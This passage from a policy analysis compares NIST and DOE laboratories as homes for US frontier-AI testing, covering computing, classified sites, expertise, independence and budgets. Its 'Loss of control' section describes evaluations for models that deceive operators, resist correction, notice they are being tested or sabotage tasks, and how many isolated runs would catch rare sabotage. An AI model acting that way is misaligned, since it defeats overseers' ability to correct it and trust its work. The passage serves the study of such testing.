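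- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

These centres have secure buildings, relevant staff and existing defence contracts. They also don't depend on money from AI developers, because their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work. They would assess the evidence, but cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service before officials authorise it. The federation accepts that an extra stage would take more time and money but thinks this is manageable.

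It also calls for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Hospitals and banks currently have no public way to find out whether they qualify for early access to a powerful model. This task would suit NIST better than its consulting role in the order, because NIST ordinarily writes criteria that many organisations can use.

The assessors would be independent of the developers, but not clearly independent of the NSA. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. The federation counts the centres' working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. These relationships would speed up the work, but an assessor that depends on an agency for future contracts may hesitate to tell it that its test is wrong.

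None of the four examples is a DOE laboratory, although 16 of the 17 DOE laboratories are also FFRDCs. Livermore or Sandia could do this job with DOE's approval, and they would have less to fear from annoying the NSA because DOE funds most of their work. Several of the developers are DOE's partners in the Genesis Mission, which gives the laboratories a different conflict of interest. Even so, checking the NSA's benchmark is probably the most useful role for the laboratories in the new system, and it wouldn't require moving any programme.

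### The transfer of officials from the NIST centre

The NIST centre had no stable leadership during these changes. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April and reportedly had to leave after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned about three months later. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

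On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The officials' names were not disclosed. Reuters summarised the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but couldn't immediately reach the White House or the Department of Commerce for comment.

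A White House official attributed the move to "coordination problems" with Commerce, which the official said had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official described the background differently, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. Both accounts may be true, in which case Commerce and the White House had tried to share control since about April, and by October the White House thought the arrangement wasn't working.

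The change may also be less formal than a transfer. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or hide findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Supporters thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

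The NSA, the Treasury, CISA and NIST share one testing scheme, so it is reasonable to want coordination. But a tester who finds something alarming in an American model would now report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whose offices also promote the country's AI policy. Commerce has a similar conflict of interest because it promotes industry, though NIST's scientists had some distance from the Secretary. Moving three people also does not give the centre more testers.

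The centre's duties aren't set by statute, so the White House could make this change without Congress, and a president could likewise give much of the centre's work to DOE by executive order. Trump could have chosen DOE in June or October, but he chose the NSA in June and the White House in October.

### DOE's place at the end of 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Because this work is consultation and policy, a seat on the Force would give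 the Energy Secretary a say in decisions about testing but wouldn't give the laboratories any models to test.

CISA has a formal role in testing as one of the three leads under section 3, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the White House had left it out of public discussion of the Force. Experts thought the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies as a result. With CISA weakened, more of the practical work probably falls to the NSA.

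DOE did receive one related task in June. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which mainly aims to get the best AI models to national-security staff quickly. It also directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing. However, the work is meant to stop adversaries from stealing or damaging the technology, rather than to find out what a model can do.

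DOE's own announcements in the autumn were about using AI. In October the department chose 18 more research projects for the Genesis Mission, bringing the first year's total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Laboratory staff may also be helping the NSA with its benchmark, since the order allows other agencies to take part. The benchmarking is classified, so they could be helping without any public announcement.

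## Whether testing needs supercomputers, classified sites and nuclear expertise

The technical case for testing frontier models at DOE's national laboratories is that they own supercomputers, run classified sites and employ nuclear-weapons scientists. Most tests need only one or two of these, and very few need a supercomputer, though DOE's supporters usually present the three together, as if every test needed them all.

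### Computing

Senator Luján's office has argued that only DOE has enough computing power to test advanced AI. The department does own three of the top four machines in the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful computers. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora placed second, third and fourth, behind China's LineShine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

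The table gives each machine's measured speed in exaFLOP per second (10¹⁸ FLOP per second). The speeds and power use of the first three come from TOP500 (2026). The figures for Lux, a new machine built for AI as well as simulation, come from OLCF, Oak Ridge's computing facility.

| Machine | Laboratory | Rank, November 2026 | Speed (exaFLOP per second) | Power (megawatts) | AI chips from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
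| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 2 | 1.809 | 29.7 | AMD |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 3 | 1.353 | 24.6 | AMD |
| Aurora | Argonne | 4 | 1.012 | 38.7 | Intel |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 14 | 0.221 | Not given | AMD |

NNSA (2026) expects two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, to be fully running at Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) plans to receive another, Discovery, in 2028.

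The ranking is a poor guide to how well a computer runs a language model. It measures how fast a computer calculates with 64-bit numbers, which are precise enough to simulate a nuclear explosion or the climate. Language models work well with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which chips process much faster. On a benchmark that mixes precisions, Frontier reached 11.4 exaFLOP per second, more than eight times its score in the main ranking, according to DataCentreNews UK. The difference is larger still for Lux, whose theoretical peak is 0.317 exaFLOP per second with 64-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit and 40 with 4-bit. For running a chatbot, testers might well prefer Lux to the machines that rank above it.

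#### An illustrative test

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters, or learned numbers, to process each token. (Many models have far more parameters in total but use only some of them at a time.) Each active parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

A test with 1,000 tasks, 100 attempts at each task and 100,000 tokens per attempt (about the length of a short novel) would use 10 billion tokens, which is generous for a test of this kind.

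- The whole test takes 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several of the bills, takes 50,000 times as much.
- An ideal machine performing 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would finish the test in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

These numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds before a test came close to needing a whole supercomputer. The example does leave out several things that make real tests require more computing power.

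When a model writes text, its chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating, so the machine would run below its ideal speed. At a tenth of that speed, the test would take five and a half hours. Long texts also take more computation per token than the simple formula gives, because generating each new token involves processing all the text before it.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. An agent that spends days trying to break into a simulated company network reads thousands of files and error messages. If the testers gave it 500 tasks, with 20 attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, it would use 500 billion tokens, which would take 10²³ FLOP to process. The machine in the example, running at a tenth of its ideal speed, would need almost 12 days. That is a lot of computing, but only a thousandth of the amount used in the training run.

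A bigger computer also solves only part of the problem with testing agents. It can run many attempts at once, but the agent has to take the steps within each attempt in order. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 14 hours to write 5 million, however many chips are available. Testers who have a week of access to an unreleased model may therefore be limited by time much more than by the number of chips.

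Retraining a model to draw out its abilities also requires computation. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing one in ordinary use, so fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a third of the original test. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to repeat what worked in its earlier attempts at a task, can take many times more because the model has to generate all those attempts first.

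Memory is often the harder limit for fine-tuning. A model with a trillion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the 2.3 terabytes of memory on one of Lux's eight-chip servers. A common way of retraining every parameter needs about 16 bytes for each, or 16 terabytes, which would fill seven of Lux's more than 500 servers. Lighter methods that train only a small add-on to the model need much less.

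One kind of test that could make good use of a large computer is testing whether a model can do AI research. Testers have to give the model chips on which to train other models, and repeat the experiment often enough to trust the result. If the best agents can make good use of thousands of chips, a test that gives them eight will underestimate them. DOE could be very helpful here, but so could any company with a large data centre.

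#### When testers need their own machines

Most of the time, testers can leave the model on the developer's computers and send it questions. They need machines of their own in a few situations:

- The questions or answers are too secret for the developer's computers.
- The testers don't want the developer to see which abilities they are looking for.
- They want to retrain the model in ways the developer's interface doesn't allow.
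- The developer publishes the weights, and the only company offering the model as a service is one that the government doesn't trust.

Even then, a few racks of AI chips are usually enough, and NIST can rent these from cloud companies, which have plenty. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing installed worldwide equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that five American cloud companies controlled about 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. NIST can also ask DOE for computing time under their 2024 memorandum without moving the testing programme.

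A traditional supercomputer can even be awkward for testing a chatbot. It runs scientists' jobs from a queue for a few hours each, whereas red-teamers want a model that runs continuously and answers at once. Oak Ridge has designed Lux for both kinds of use, and OLCF warns scientists that it may reserve some of the chips for continuously running services. A developer that has tuned its model for one company's chips may also need weeks of engineering to get it running well on another's, and a badly adapted model could score lower than it should.

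The need for computing power is therefore a weak argument for using the labs in most tests. It is stronger for AI-research tests and the longest agent tasks, and strongest when the model has to run on a classified network, where NIST can't use the developer's servers. But in that case the main reason to use the labs is the need for secrecy, and the speed of their computers matters little.

### Classified sites

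A tester may have to protect the questions, the answers or the weights. Each creates different problems, though people often call all three "classified testing".

#### Questions

The questions testers ask a model can themselves reveal secrets. If a tester asks how to exploit a software flaw that only the NSA knows about, anybody who can read the developer's logs learns that the flaw exists. A question that mentions a secret detail of a warhead reveals that detail in the same way. Even questions that are harmless individually can together show which attacks worry the government most, or which defences it thinks are weak. Testers can't send such questions to an ordinary commercial server, so they need a copy of the model on a network approved for classified information.

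Many testers keep their questions private only so that developers can't train models on them. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, kept the questions in DualChem, a chemistry test it made with the NIST centre, private for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This precaution requires a contract and a reasonably secure computer, not a classified site. DOE's supporters will greatly overstate the need for classified facilities if they count every private test as a reason for them.

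#### Answers

A public question can also produce a classified answer. Encyclopedias explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but a capable model asked the same question might add details they don't contain, and the tester can't know in advance whether it will. If the model produces real weapons information on an ordinary laptop, security staff have to trace every copy, including the one in the developer's records. It's therefore safer to begin nuclear tests on a classified system, even when the questions are public.

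A model's dangerous answers in other fields are often sensitive but not classified. For example, a model might find a new way into a hospital's computers. Private security researchers regularly find such flaws, and they normally tell the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing. They don't need a government clearance to do this.

#### Weights

A commercial model's weights are a trade secret, not classified information. The company will want them protected from theft, and a classified network would do that well, but it isn't the only acceptable place to keep them. Developers already keep the same weights on their own commercial servers, which millions of people use.

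The situation changes if testers fine-tune the model on classified material. A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them later, so the testers would have to treat the new copy as classified too. They couldn't return it to the developer, whose engineers would need clearances to examine it and see what had gone wrong.

Moving a model into a classified network is also much easier than getting the results out, because someone with the right authority has to read the transcripts and decide what the developer may see. NNSA and Anthropic avoided this problem with their nuclear classifier, but they had to design the whole project around doing so. Using a classified network for a test that doesn't need one is therefore harmful, because the people who could fix the model will learn less.

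#### What Venado shows about hosting

The best public example of a commercial frontier model on a laboratory's classified computer is OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in January 2025 to install o1 or another of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year, and in August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the computer was running o3. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip, and scientists from all three weapons laboratories share it.

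This shows that a leading developer was willing to put a valuable model on a government computer inside a weapons laboratory, and that the laboratory could make it work. Lab director Thom Mason called the deployment the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national-security work on a government computer of this kind.

Los Alamos installed o3 to help its scientists with problems such as how plutonium ages, not to test the model's safety. The listed use closest to safety is "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", and the laboratory didn't explain what that would involve. NNSA (2025) likewise presented the installation as a way to speed up national-security research. Scientists who use a model every day will notice some of what it can and can't do, but they aren't trying to make it help a terrorist, and nobody is scoring its answers.

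Timing would also be a problem for tests before release. About seven months passed between the agreement and the August announcement, and OpenAI had already released o3 in April. Part of the delay came from moving the whole computer to a new network, so the next model should take less time. But under the 2026 framework for testing models' hacking abilities, the government gets at most 30 days with an unreleased model. To use that time well, a laboratory would need the hardware, software and legal agreement in place before the model arrived.

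The NSA and the rest of the Department of Defense also have classified computers, and some commercial clouds are approved to handle secret data. But they mostly lack DOE's authority and staff to work with Restricted Data, which makes DOE's sites hard to replace for nuclear tests. The NSA can use its own sites for classified hacking tests.

### Expertise

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has, which takes more than checking whether its answers are correct. Testers should say who the attacker is, which obstacle the model removes, and how much faster, more reliable or better hidden the attack becomes. Somebody on the team therefore has to know what stops people from carrying out such an attack. That knowledge is available in university libraries for some fields but classified for others.

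#### Nuclear weapons

Only people with access to Restricted Data can reliably judge a model's answers about weapon design. If a model suggests a shape for a component, a university physicist without this access can check the equations but can't compare the suggestion with real designs or past nuclear test results. A panel of such physicists could score the model's answers but would have no way to verify the scores.

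This is a very good argument for NNSA, but it covers only part of nuclear risk. A terrorist group's greatest obstacle is usually getting enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not designing the bomb. A model could help the group get this material by suggesting front companies, smuggling routes or ways to deceive inspectors. Former inspectors, customs officers and export-control lawyers know a great deal about these methods, much of it from public cases. Radiological weapons also involve fewer design secrets, because they don't need a nuclear explosion. NNSA has experts on all of this, but there are also experts elsewhere.

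#### Biology

The Atomic Energy Act makes knowledge about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone works it out, but no American law does the same for knowledge about viruses. Biologists publish most of what they learn, including work that could be misused, so a virologist without a clearance can often judge whether a model's advice is sound.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows that an organisation outside DOE and NIST can run a 153-person trial of whether AI helps novices with biology. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and none of the researchers lists a national laboratory as an affiliation. One works at METR, and the funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. NIST's only visible contribution was a public random-number service, which a statistician used to assign participants to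 the two groups.

The experiment was more demanding than the one with ten people at Los Alamos. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory built for work with moderately hazardous microbes. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, steps that resemble those for making a dangerous one. The researchers told them the goal but gave them no protocol, equipment training or list of the right ingredients. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The people who checked the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

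Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for much higher rates, about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, so the trial was too small to answer its main question. It would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI got further through the individual steps. Using a statistical model chosen after seeing the results, the researchers estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from a slight disadvantage (0.74) to a large benefit (2.62).

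The trial's weaknesses have little to do with who ran it. A weapons laboratory would have needed just as many beginners and had the same trouble predicting how many would finish. Cleared experts could have helped interpret the result. For instance, the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and intelligence analysts may know whether those steps have stopped real groups. They may also know methods from old state weapons programmes that were never published. But analysts can give that advice without running the experiment. The researchers' advisory board, which reviewed the ethical risks and approved publication, already included national-security experts.

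DOE has serious biologists, and under the 2024 memorandum it can run its own biological tests. But it's one of several centres of expertise, and the government's laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens belong to other departments, including Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services.

#### Chemistry

Chemistry is similar, although some details of how to make and spread chemical weapons are still classified. DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, is the clearest example of a weapons-related test that the NIST centre produced without DOE in the lead. Under a research agreement from February 2025, Scale contributed its experience in building tests and the government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop.

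*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory work such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Each could come from an honest researcher or from someone with bad intentions, which makes the test harder to pass by refusing everything that sounds alarming. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50 per cent, and the best scored about 67 per cent. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway.

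Scale also tried the questions on people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32 per cent to about 48 per cent with a model's help. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice, but these people weren't beginners. Even with help, they scored slightly below the average model working alone. If the people and the models answered comparable questions, that suggests people sometimes ignored good advice or trusted the wrong answer. A higher score on written questions also doesn't show that anyone could do the work in a laboratory, which is what the biology trial tried to find out.

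Sehwag writes that unnamed "U.S. Government subject-matter experts" helped to set DualChem's scope and categories, and some of them may well have come from DOE's laboratories. Livermore has chemists who analyse samples for the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, so it would have been sensible to ask them. Any laboratory staff who did help were advising a project that NIST and a private company ran. DualChem is good evidence that NIST can get expert help without giving up the lead.

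The questions cover ordinary laboratory chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses, not the classified details of a military nerve agent, so they aren't evidence that NIST can do every chemical test this way. Testing a model on those details would need chemists with security clearances and a classified computer. DOE could provide both, and so could the Army, which has its own chemical-defence laboratory.

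#### Cyberattack

A program can score the results of many hacking tasks, so no person has to judge them. Writing good tasks takes skill, but thousands of people without security clearances have that skill and work at private security companies. The software flaws that the NSA keeps secret are useful for a harder set of tests.

DOE has an advantage in testing for attacks on power stations, pipelines and the electric grid. A tester who understands only office networks may not know what happens to a turbine when someone changes a setting, and so may not be able to tell whether an attack would cause damage or just trip a safety switch. Livermore's Stormbreaker platform is meant for questions like these. It would make sense for the NSA or NIST to borrow it, but attacks on infrastructure are a small part of hacking.

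#### Loss of control

Evaluators testing for loss of control check whether a model deceives its operators, resists correction or pursues aims that nobody gave it. This work needs machine-learning researchers, who are scarce and many of whom work at AI companies, universities or non-profits such as METR. Experience maintaining nuclear warheads does not specially prepare someone to notice when a language model has inferred that it is being tested.

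These testers most need deep access to the model: its written reasoning, its internal activations and an honest account of how the developer trained it. They may also need a lot of computing power, because the worrying behaviour can be rare. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent). They should run an agent they suspect of misbehaving on a system it can't leave. A classified site would provide one, but so would any computer without an outside connection if someone competent set it up.

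The national laboratories also employ many machine-learning researchers who could run such tests, and a supporter of DOE could fairly point this out. But the same argument would apply to any organisation that hired enough good researchers. For assessing nuclear answers, by contrast, hiring good physicists would not be enough for NIST. The physicists would also have to go through DOE's clearance process and then have years of access to DOE's secrets.

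### Needs by risk area

The table shows whether testing for each kind of risk needs supercomputers, classified sites or nuclear expertise. "Modest computing" means up to a few racks of AI chips, whoever owns them. The entries are rough judgements, and an unusual test could easily need more than the table shows.

| Risk area | Computing | Classified site | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon design | Modest, but on a secret network | Yes, from the start | Specialists cleared for Restricted Data, nearly all of them in or around DOE |
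| Nuclear smuggling and radiological weapons | Modest | Sometimes, for intelligence on real groups and methods | NNSA, other agencies and some outside specialists |
| Biological weapons | Modest; a study of beginners needs a biology laboratory more than chips | Seldom, mainly for intelligence and old weapons programmes | Virologists and microbiologists, with cleared advisers |
| Chemical weapons | Modest | For classified production and delivery methods | Chemists, with cleared specialists from DOE or the Army for the hardest questions |
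| Cyberattack in general | Modest for short tasks, large for long agent tasks | For secret flaws and methods | Private and government security researchers; the NSA for secret flaws |
| Cyberattack on energy systems | Modest to large, plus simulated equipment | Sometimes, for known weaknesses in real plants | Engineers who know the equipment, many of them at DOE laboratories |
| Loss of control and automated AI research | Potentially very large | No, but testers may need an isolated network | Machine-learning researchers with deep access to the model |

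## Independence, money, openness and speed compared

For most of these risks, NIST and DOE could each hire the specialists and computers they needed or borrow them from the other, so the choice depends on what kind of institutions they are. A tester that owes a company favours may go easy on it, and one that needs ten months may report on a model that most customers have stopped using.

### Ties to the companies

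At the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" on 28 February 2025, scientists at nine national laboratories tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. The event was partly a test of the models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote that it had joined the other laboratories to "systematically evaluate" them, and participants were to collect data on how well the models did realistic tasks, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*. But OpenAI organised the event, as The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic* reported. Energy Secretary Chris Wright joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at Oak Ridge and wrote that AI development "is a race that the United States must win".

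OpenAI also supplied the best-known figures. *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* lists 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts, though The Hill reported nearly 1,000 scientists. About five prompts per question is enough for a scientist to form an impression of a model but not to measure how reliable it is. The session was a sensible way to find out whether the models were useful, but it would be a poor way to decide whether one was dangerous, because the company that organised it wanted it to go well.

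DOE's dealings with developers have since grown much larger. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists the first partners in the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to speed up science with AI. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the five developers that have testing agreements with the NIST centre. In July 2026 DOE announced that its Genesis partners had committed more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to AI models and direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). By November the partners' AI tools and computing were worth $2.5 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

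The conflict of interest is probably smaller than the $2.5 billion suggests. Some of the money presumably comes from chip makers and cloud companies whose products the laboratories wouldn't be testing for danger, and companies tend to value their credits at list price. Even so, if a team at Livermore concluded that a partner's new model would help someone attack the power grid, it would be criticising a company whose models and computers its colleagues were using for free.

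The Genesis partners may also influence how DOE checks models. According to DOE, members drive the consortium's working groups, whose subjects include "AI model development and validation". Validation here probably means checking scientific models against experiments, but it would be awkward if companies helped write methods that DOE later used to judge their products.

DOE's supporters can fairly reply that NIST isn't independent of industry either. Its centre needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and it has recruited from companies whose models it tests. Paul Christiano, its first head of safety, had worked at OpenAI, and Collin Burns, its director for four days, had worked at Anthropic.

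NIST has joined the Genesis Mission too. In August 2026 it announced a memorandum with DOE's Office of Science and said it would contribute two projects with the non-profit MITRE. One is meant to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and the other will develop AI agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure and repair the damage. The announcement doesn't mention the testing centre, so NIST's conflict of interest is smaller than that of DOE, whose laboratories all belong to the Genesis consortium.

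The administration's reasons for funding the centre are more worrying. It asked Congress for more money partly so that the centre could promote "global adoption of American AI" and American "marketplace dominance", according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). An examiner with those goals has a reason to keep quiet about faults in American models, even if no company gives it anything.

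Either agency could lose access to unreleased models by annoying a developer, but DOE could also lose free computing that its scientists rely on. That makes NIST's centre somewhat more independent. The evidence is thin because it concerns only incentives. Neither agency is known to have changed a result to please a company, though DOE publishes so few results that outsiders would probably not notice if it did.

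### The Atomic Energy Commission precedent

DOE could try to solve the problem by separating its testers from the scientists who work with the companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a predecessor of DOE, tried something similar. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run the nuclear-weapons programme, and in 1954 told it to promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. In 1961 the AEC moved its licensing staff into a separate branch. But both sides answered to the same commissioners, and the side that developed reactors controlled most of the money for safety research.

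The arrangement didn't convince critics. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, Oak Ridge scientists testified that they doubted the AEC's safety criteria were strict enough. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and put the laboratories and weapons work in a separate agency, which became part of DOE in 1977. DOE therefore descends from the part of the AEC that built and promoted reactors.

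This history is a reason to avoid a purely internal split, but the comparison isn't exact. The AEC could refuse a company a licence, whereas DOE has no such power over AI developers, so the companies have less to gain from influencing it. The comparison would be much closer if Congress made DOE's tests compulsory.

DOE already partly separates using AI from testing it. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission, while NNSA runs the nuclear tests. But the Genesis consortium includes the three weapons laboratories and five of NNSA's other sites. Los Alamos could be using an OpenAI model to study plutonium while testing the same model for nuclear risks, with one director responsible for both. To be credible, the testers would need their own budget and a way to report to Congress without permission from the officials who run Genesis.

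Even that might not be enough. Congress didn't trust DOE to check the safety of its own weapons sites, and in 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body that reviews the sites and publishes recommendations.

The NRC pays DOE's laboratories to do some of its safety research, but it chooses the questions and decides how to act on the findings. NIST could use the laboratories in the same way, which would keep most of their expertise available without putting DOE in charge of judging its partners' models.

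### Money

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026. Federal Budget IQ quotes the accompanying instructions, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI work and "up to" $10 million of that for the testing centre. The $10 million was therefore a maximum, but members of Congress describe it as "allocated" in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Gates and Szakal, who are NIST officials, put the centre's budget at $11.0 million but don't explain the extra million.

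The centre's budget is tiny by either figure. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much money, according to ABC News. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Reliable figures for the centre's headcount are hard to find, and NIST describes its teams only as "small".

Various groups have said what a proper centre would cost. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year. A larger plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would keep testing in Commerce and give it its own very secure computers. The table compares these sums with some of DOE's, including an award round reported in Graham's (2026) *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission,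 quantum computing initiatives*.

| Programme | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST centre, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Testing and research on AI models |
| NIST centre, request for fiscal 2027 | $28.0 million | The same, expanded |
| Federation's proposed centre | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Testing, emergency response and research |
| One round of Genesis awards, October 2026 | $159 million | Scientific projects |
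| NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science, request for fiscal 2027 | $200.1 million | Nuclear devices and materials; some AI testing |
| Los Alamos | Around $5 billion a year | Mostly nuclear weapons |

That one round of awards would pay for the NIST centre for almost 16 years at its 2026 funding level. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a larger sum, though other departments, including Defense and Agriculture, are also taking part.

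DOE can't simply move this money to AI testing. Congress divides the department's budget into accounts for purposes such as weapons, science and nonproliferation, and federal law requires agencies to spend money only on the purpose Congress provided it for. The restriction also applies inside each laboratory, where scientists charge their hours to particular projects. If a fusion researcher at Oak Ridge spends a week red-teaming a chatbot, the lab has to charge that week to a project that can legally pay for it.

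A laboratory can, however, spend a few per cent of its budget on research of its own choosing, which is how Los Alamos paid for its trial with ten beginners. Another agency can also hire a laboratory, but the laboratory will charge overheads for guards, buildings and managers. One full-time scientist can easily cost a customer $400,000 a year, so the NIST centre's entire budget would pay for about 25 of them.

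DOE could still save the government money on equipment. The Federation's plan would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion over five years, and its set-up costs include secure computers of a kind DOE already runs. But the testers' salaries would cost at least as much at DOE. Congress could also get much of the saving without moving the programme. The same plan, set out in IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would have the centre use classified DOE or Defense Department sites for its top-secret work.

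The centre's place in NIST also makes its budget harder to protect. Under the administration's request for 2027, the centre's budget would grow two and a half times, while funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST's other scientists might reasonably resent the difference. The House proposed a similar total for the laboratories, and Congress was still working on the budget as an 11 December funding deadline approached.

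### Staff and buildings

Both agencies have had trouble keeping staff. According to reports in February 2025, the administration would dismiss about 500 newer employees at NIST and make significant cuts at the AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) objected to these plans. DOE lost about 21 per cent of its staff between mid-January and early June 2025, most of them through a government-wide resignation scheme, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

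By July 2026 DOE had lost more than 2,700 federal employees, who had a combined 29,792 years of service, or about 11 years each. Staff who manage grants and contracts left in especially large numbers. The number of grants managers fell by 47 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026).

These figures exclude almost all of the laboratory scientists who would run the tests, because they work for contractors, and the breakdown by occupation leaves out NNSA. The losses still matter because a testing programme would also need federal staff in Washington to write its budget, negotiate with developers and supervise the laboratories.

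The state of NIST's buildings is another common complaint. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported in 2023 that NIST needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year into the mid-2030s to reverse the buildings' decay (Thomas, 2023, *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities*). Most buildings at its main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, date from the 1960s. A corroded pipe fitting there caused a flood that destroyed instruments worth $5.2 million, according to Physics Today. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bringing Transparency to Federal R&D Infrastructure Costs* says that failing steam pipes, electrical faults and black mold have cut research productivity by 10 to 40 per cent.

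NIST reported a maintenance backlog of more than $3 billion, but the 2027 budget request includes only $34 million for repairs and improvements after operating costs. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly 90 years.

But this is a weak argument for moving AI testing to DOE. AIP reported that an official review gave poor ratings to nearly 40 per cent of DOE's facilities too. Leaks and vibration are most harmful to delicate measuring instruments, and testing a chatbot takes little more than a desk, a secure connection and reliable electricity. The NIST centre also has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so its staff needn't work in the worst buildings.

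### Openness

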